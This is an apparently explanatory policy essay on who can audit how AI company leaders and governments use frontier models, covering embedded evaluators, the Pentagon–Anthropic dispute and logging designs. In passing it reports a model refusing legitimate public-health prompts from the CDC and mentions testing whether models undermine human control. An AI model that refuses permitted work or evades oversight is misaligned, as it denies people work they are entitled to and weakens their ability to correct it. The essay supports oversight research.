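In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

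In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and opposes letting compliance with it protect companies from lawsuits. If Congress agreed, a state could add a rule on leaders' queries, and someone who sued a company might be able to obtain its logs.

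Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

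OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but the pilot OpenAI launched in November gives four organisations access for specific projects. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said they can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

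One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model can miss risks that arise while the company is using it internally. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. That could involve reading some internal sessions, but the assignment covers the models' behavior and not executives' reasons for using them.

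The publication rules would also make it hard to expose a leader. Suppose an employee tells Apollo's team that an executive has been using an unlogged model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. That right is valuable because a refusal would at least attract attention. Apollo can also describe how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

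Evaluators can check a company only against rules it has adopted. If Anthropic committed to logging every executive's sessions, METR could test whether the logs were complete. Without that commitment, an evaluator who found a gap in the logs could not report it as a violation.

### Boards and staff committees

A board is the obvious first choice because it can dismiss the chief executive, but a popular leader can survive that decision. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, in a dispute that was not about how he had used a model. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

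Directors also work part-time and can't read thousands of sessions. They would need an auditor who reports to them and whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Anthropic has partly independent oversight, through an outside trust that appoints some of its directors. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The company could give the trust a similar power over reviews of leaders' queries.

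A committee of employees would understand the systems better than most directors, and might know when an executive's explanation made no sense. But its members would depend on the executive for their jobs. NPR reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees this autumn, including one who had been its contact for two outside evaluators. The three have since said they fear the company is retreating from its promise on evaluators. Even if their dismissals were unrelated to that work, a committee's members would notice how easily a company can replace the people evaluators rely on. A committee would be safer if it could report to the board and a regulator, and if the law protected its members from dismissal while they served.

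### Outside auditors and the problem of capture

Outside auditors don't work for the chief executive, but they may grow too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

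Personal ties have not stopped METR from publishing findings that were awkward for Anthropic. One recent report on how much the company was using AI to speed up its own research prompted calls for new regulation. But reporting on a technology is easier than accusing a chief executive whose permission METR needs for access to the company.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies announced a large business partnership in December 2025. A law could set stricter standards, require auditors to rotate every few years, and fund them through a fee on the whole industry so that no single company could cut off their income.

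A regulator would solve the problem of permission, since a company can't order a government inspector to leave. Amodei's comparison with banks is weak for the same reason, because bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. But legal powers don't prevent regulatory capture. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, alleged that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

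A regulator could pose a different danger, because company leaders' queries might reveal whom they support politically or how they plan to challenge a government decision, and a government could use that against them. The regulator should therefore see individual sessions only for a specific, recorded reason, and someone outside the government should keep the log of what it reads. The regulator would also be vulnerable to pressure, like other [reviewers whom a leader can dismiss](#), so legislators from more than one party should receive its findings.

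### Trade secrets and private conversations

AI companies already share valuable secrets with outsiders. Financial auditors read confidential contracts, and Anthropic shows some external reviewers the passages it removes from its public risk reports and asks whether the removals were justified. Companies will still object that their leaders' sessions contain some of their most valuable secrets, such as plans for the next model. To protect those secrets, reviewers could work on the company's premises and publish only whether the queries followed the rules. The more complete the reviewers' access, the more easily a company can withhold details from the public without asking readers to trust the company alone.

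Executives also have a stronger claim to confidentiality than a police officer searching a database. They may ask a model about a possible takeover, a colleague's illness or a lawyer's advice, and might stop using the logged service if they expected strangers to read everything. Police forces can require all searches to be for official business, but a chief executive's official and private uses of a model are harder to separate.

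One answer is to let leaders discuss private matters with an ordinary public model, under the same privacy rules as everyone else, and to record every session with an unreleased or less restricted model in the audit log. Software could screen the recorded sessions first, and a separate lawyer could remove legal advice before the reviewer saw it, as prosecutors' offices sometimes do with seized documents. The company would also need to keep leaders from running [unlogged copies](#) of these models.

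An AI company has few enough leaders that it could review every session they run. If ten executives each started 20 sessions a day, reading all 200 at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, or roughly two full-time reviewers. Long agent sessions would take more time, and the reviewers would also need to cover aides who might make requests on an executive's behalf, but full review would still be feasible. It would make the company much more likely to notice a single improper query than a police force that samples 3 percent.

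## Who can review how governments use frontier models?

When a government uses a frontier model for secret work, the agency often holds the only full log, if anyone keeps one. The company that built the model usually can't see the queries, and freedom of information laws exempt much of what an outside reviewer would most want to read. A law could give an independent reviewer access even to the sessions of a head of government, but it would be hard to stop a determined leader from using an unlogged system.

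### Who holds the log

When a ministry, police force or army uses a commercial model, up to three organisations might keep a log: the company that built the model, the cloud company or contractor that runs it, and the agency itself. Which of them do depends mostly on the contract and the network.

| How officials reach the model | Who is likely to hold the log | What the model's builder can see |
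|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot account | The builder, and the official through the account history | The prompts, within its privacy rules |
| A contractor's software that uses the model | The contractor, the agency or both | Whatever the contractor passes on |
| A service with zero data retention | The agency, if it chooses to keep a log | Queries as they arrive, but no copy afterwards |
| A classified network | The agency or a contractor with clearance | Normally nothing |

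For example, a police force that buys report-writing software may deal only with the seller. It may never learn which company keeps its officers' prompts unless it asks before signing the contract.

Scientific American reports that Claude reached classified systems in late 2024 through a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts there or enforce its usage policy by technical means. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives prompts risk scores but can't block anything. Anthropic can't read the scores, and it isn't publicly known who does.

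Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it can influence the Pentagon's use of a model only before the military starts using it. Its staff hold security clearances but have no right to see the log of the military's use, so secrecy alone does not explain why they can't review it.

Keeping the builder out protects military secrets, but it means that someone else has to do the reviewing.

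### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American strikes on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which relies on Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets.

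In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Claude's role. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he replied, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web pointed out that these statements are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic can't confirm that a human made a meaningful decision if it doesn't know how the military used Claude.

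Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If a log recorded when an officer opened each proposed target, what evidence the system displayed and when the officer approved the strike, a reviewer could see whether the decision took an hour or five seconds. The log might also show whether anyone had checked how old the intelligence was.

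Such a review would be possible despite the volume. US forces had reportedly struck 13,000 targets by 6 April. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 6,500 hours, or about four months for a team of ten. The team would need security clearances and a legal right to see the log that the Pentagon could not revoke.

### Limits set by a company, or by elected government?

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

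On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to concede. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but allowed agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems. The Minab strike happened the next day, so the military was still using Claude during the phase-out.

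The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but says it can't become part of military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

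Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the military could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal.

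Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with huge amounts of data about Americans. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that private companies should stay out of operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two limits concerned broad areas of use. He had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about, and had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

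The fear of sabotage is the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. By August the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, and it did not dispute that the company had no access to a model after the military deployed it. The worry about dependence is stronger, because a commander who had to call a company during an operation would have a real problem, even if Anthropic offered this as a way to relax its rules. A model can also refuse a task because of its training, without anyone interfering. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

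Anthropic's worry about the law is reasonable too. "All lawful uses" includes anything Congress has not banned, and the department's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful. For instance, the government can already buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, and AI makes it much easier to combine those records into profiles.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained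 AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

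The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon will not settle who reviews the queries, whichever side wins. Anthropic could not have told whether the Pentagon was obeying its limits even if they had stayed in the contract, and if the Pentagon's wording prevails, someone still has to check that each use is lawful. Either version requires a complete log and a reviewer who doesn't work for the Pentagon.

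### When a prompt is a public record

In January 2025 the British government received a request for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The request noted that he could export it from his account with OpenAI's tool (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *FOI2025-00038*, 2025). The department refused. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, the department said the history included personal prompts, so New Scientist magazine asked again for only those he had made in an official capacity. The department released these on 11 March (*FOI2025-00120*, 2025).

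The release suggests that a minister's conversations with a chatbot can count as official information like any other document. The prompts were harmless. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant.

It also exposes two weaknesses. The request relied on an account that kept its history, so a minister who used a service with zero data retention might have had nothing to export. The department also first sorted the official prompts from the personal ones itself. A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but would first have to suspect that the department had hidden something.

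British law would have let the government withhold prompts that were more sensitive. It exempts information from or about the intelligence agencies, and lets departments withhold other material to protect national security or the development of policy, normally after weighing the public interest. A minister's question to a model about how to respond to a strike could easily fall under at least one of these exemptions.

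In the United States, the Federal Records Act covers agency records. These can include AI logs, but only if the agency has preserved them or they are worth preserving as evidence of its work, so an agency could argue that a prompt is just a passing note. Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold properly classified material and internal deliberations less than 25 years old.

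The Presidential Records Act makes the official records of the president, the vice president and their closest staff public property, but the president manages them while in office. The public can't request them until five years after the president leaves, and a president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. Staff who send official messages from private accounts must copy them to an official account within 20 days. But that rule defines electronic messages as communications between individuals, so it arguably doesn't cover a conversation with a chatbot.

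Records law helps a query audit more by requiring agencies to keep logs than by making those logs public. A reviewer with a clearance can read unpublished prompts, but only if the agency hasn't deleted them.

### Forethought's proposals for government logs

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* starts from the worry that AI could replace people who would refuse an improper order, as some South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. A recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. During that time, outsiders may have no comparable model for checking the government's work.

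Forethought makes four proposals that bear directly on query audits in the United States.

A law could require comprehensive logging of government AI use and make the logs federal records. Agencies could then no longer treat prompts as temporary notes, and would need approval from the National Archives to destroy them. But the law would not cover White House staff whose papers fall under the Presidential Records Act unless Congress changed that act too.

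It also proposes software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to a body outside the agency, ideally a congressional committee or a court like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. This would help because courts otherwise see only the cases someone brings them. However, a model that carries out an improper order may be behaving as its makers intended, so the software would have to report suspicious requests too. A committee would need its own technical staff to deal with the false alarms.

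The third proposal is to strengthen the GAO so that it can audit the use of AI in national security. The GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds records, but federal law bars it from suing over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress would have to narrow that exception, not just add staff, or the GAO could be shut out of the most sensitive systems.

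Finally, Forethought would make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the intelligence inspector general had judged it urgent and credible. A direct route would avoid such delays. But whistleblowers will become rarer if AI does more of the work, so this proposal can only supplement the logs.

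Forethought considers the annual defence and intelligence bills the best way to enact the four proposals, because Congress has to pass those bills and can attach other measures to them. No bill appears to contain all four. Democrats will have more reason to pursue them when they take control of Congress in January 2027, but the president could veto a bill, and a rule that only one party wants may not survive the next election.

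### A design for a head of government's office

A head of government's office is the hardest place to audit, because the leader can pressure almost everyone in the executive. The design below is for an imaginary prime minister's office and would require legislation.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who holds the log? | The office keeps a working copy. The national archives keep a second, encrypted copy that the office can add to but not change |
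| Who may open it? | A commissioner, and only with a recorded reason. Opening a session takes two keys, one held by the commissioner and one by the archives |
| What triggers a review? | A random sample, a staff complaint, a missing entry, an attempt to loosen the model's limits, or a request about a politician, judge, journalist or whistleblower |
| Who is told? | The user, once the evidence is safe; for serious findings, the senior government and opposition members of a parliamentary committee; the public, through yearly counts and edited findings |

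Parliament would appoint the commissioner with the opposition's agreement, and only Parliament could dismiss them. Parliament would also set the budgets of the commissioner and the archives' log unit, so that the prime minister could not underfund either.

Suppose an aide asks the model to gather what the government knows about the finances of the opposition leader:

1. The system asks the aide who ordered the work. The aide names the prime minister's chief of staff, who receives a message asking for confirmation.
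2. The system sends the session to the archives, including the documents the model opened and everything it wrote.
3. The opposition leader's name triggers a review, and the commissioner opens the session within two working days.
4. The commissioner compares the stated reason with other records. If the opposition leader is about to receive secret briefings, a security check might be proper. If not, the commissioner looks for related sessions by other aides and questions the chief of staff.
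5. If the explanation fails, the commissioner tells the two committee members and, if there may have been a crime, the prosecutors. The prime minister can respond but can't stop the report.

The workload is manageable. If 100 staff each ran 15 sessions a day, there would be 1,500 sessions. Suppose the software flagged 3 percent of them, the commissioner sampled another 2 percent at random, and reviewers also read 25 sessions run by or for the prime minister personally. That makes 100 sessions a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 17 hours, which is enough work for just over two full-time reviewers. Investigations would need more staff time.

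### Where the design could fail

Like company executives, ministers may hold back if they expect strangers to read their sessions. Users could therefore mark a session as legal advice or a confidential discussion between ministers. A separate lawyer would check a sample of those labels to deter staff from marking everything confidential. The commissioner would need a judge's permission to open a properly marked session.

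In the United States, such a law would probably face a constitutional challenge. In 1974 the Supreme Court accepted that presidents have a privilege for confidential conversations, but ordered Richard Nixon to hand over White House recordings for a criminal trial. His own staff had held the tapes, and one had an 18½-minute gap that nobody has fully explained. In 1977 the Court upheld a law that gave government archivists custody of his tapes and papers. But Nixon had left office by then, and the archivists were part of the executive branch. A sitting president could argue that sending every session to an outside custodian goes much further.

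The strongest objection to a second copy is the risk of espionage, since a prime minister's prompts could reveal negotiating positions or the location of troops. The archives could keep their copy on a sealed machine inside the prime minister's secure building, with only a [hash](#) leaving each hour. The office could still unplug or destroy the machine, but the missing hash would reveal this within an hour. This seems better than sending the text elsewhere, although a fire or a raid could destroy both copies.

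Political opponents could also misuse the logs. An opposition politician on the committee could leak an embarrassing session, and a new government could search its predecessor's logs for a scandal. The committee should therefore receive findings, and see the text of a session only when it needs that text to judge them. A new prime minister should not have access to the previous one's sessions, except for documents needed to continue the work of government. The commissioner's searches also need a log, which a judge could review. Some risk would remain, because even a fair finding can end a career if someone releases it just before an election. Parliament would do best to pass the rules well before an election, when neither side knows whose sessions they will cover.

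Logging should cause almost no delay in a crisis, because nobody has to approve the query. If the connection to the archives fails, the model should keep working while a sealed local device stores the log entries, then sends them when the connection returns. Every lost connection would trigger a review, so staff could not invent an emergency to avoid being logged. The law could require a second person's consent for a few actions, such as switching off logging or removing the model's limits, since neither should be necessary to respond to an attack.

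But a review two days later can't stop a leader who is using a model to seize power that night. The system could alert the commissioner and both committee members within minutes of certain events, such as an attempt to switch off the log or a request to plan the use of troops against Parliament. The list of events would have to be very short, because a false alarm during a real attack could distract the people dealing with it or start a political crisis.

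The prime minister could also avoid the log by using a private phone, a party official's account or a model run by a friendly company. The law could require all official business to go through the logged system, and the commissioner could look for important decisions that have no record there. But a missing record would be weak evidence that the prime minister avoided the log, because a leader can make many decisions without AI. The commissioner would probably have to wait for an aide to come forward, or for the company that ran the other model to report what it had seen.
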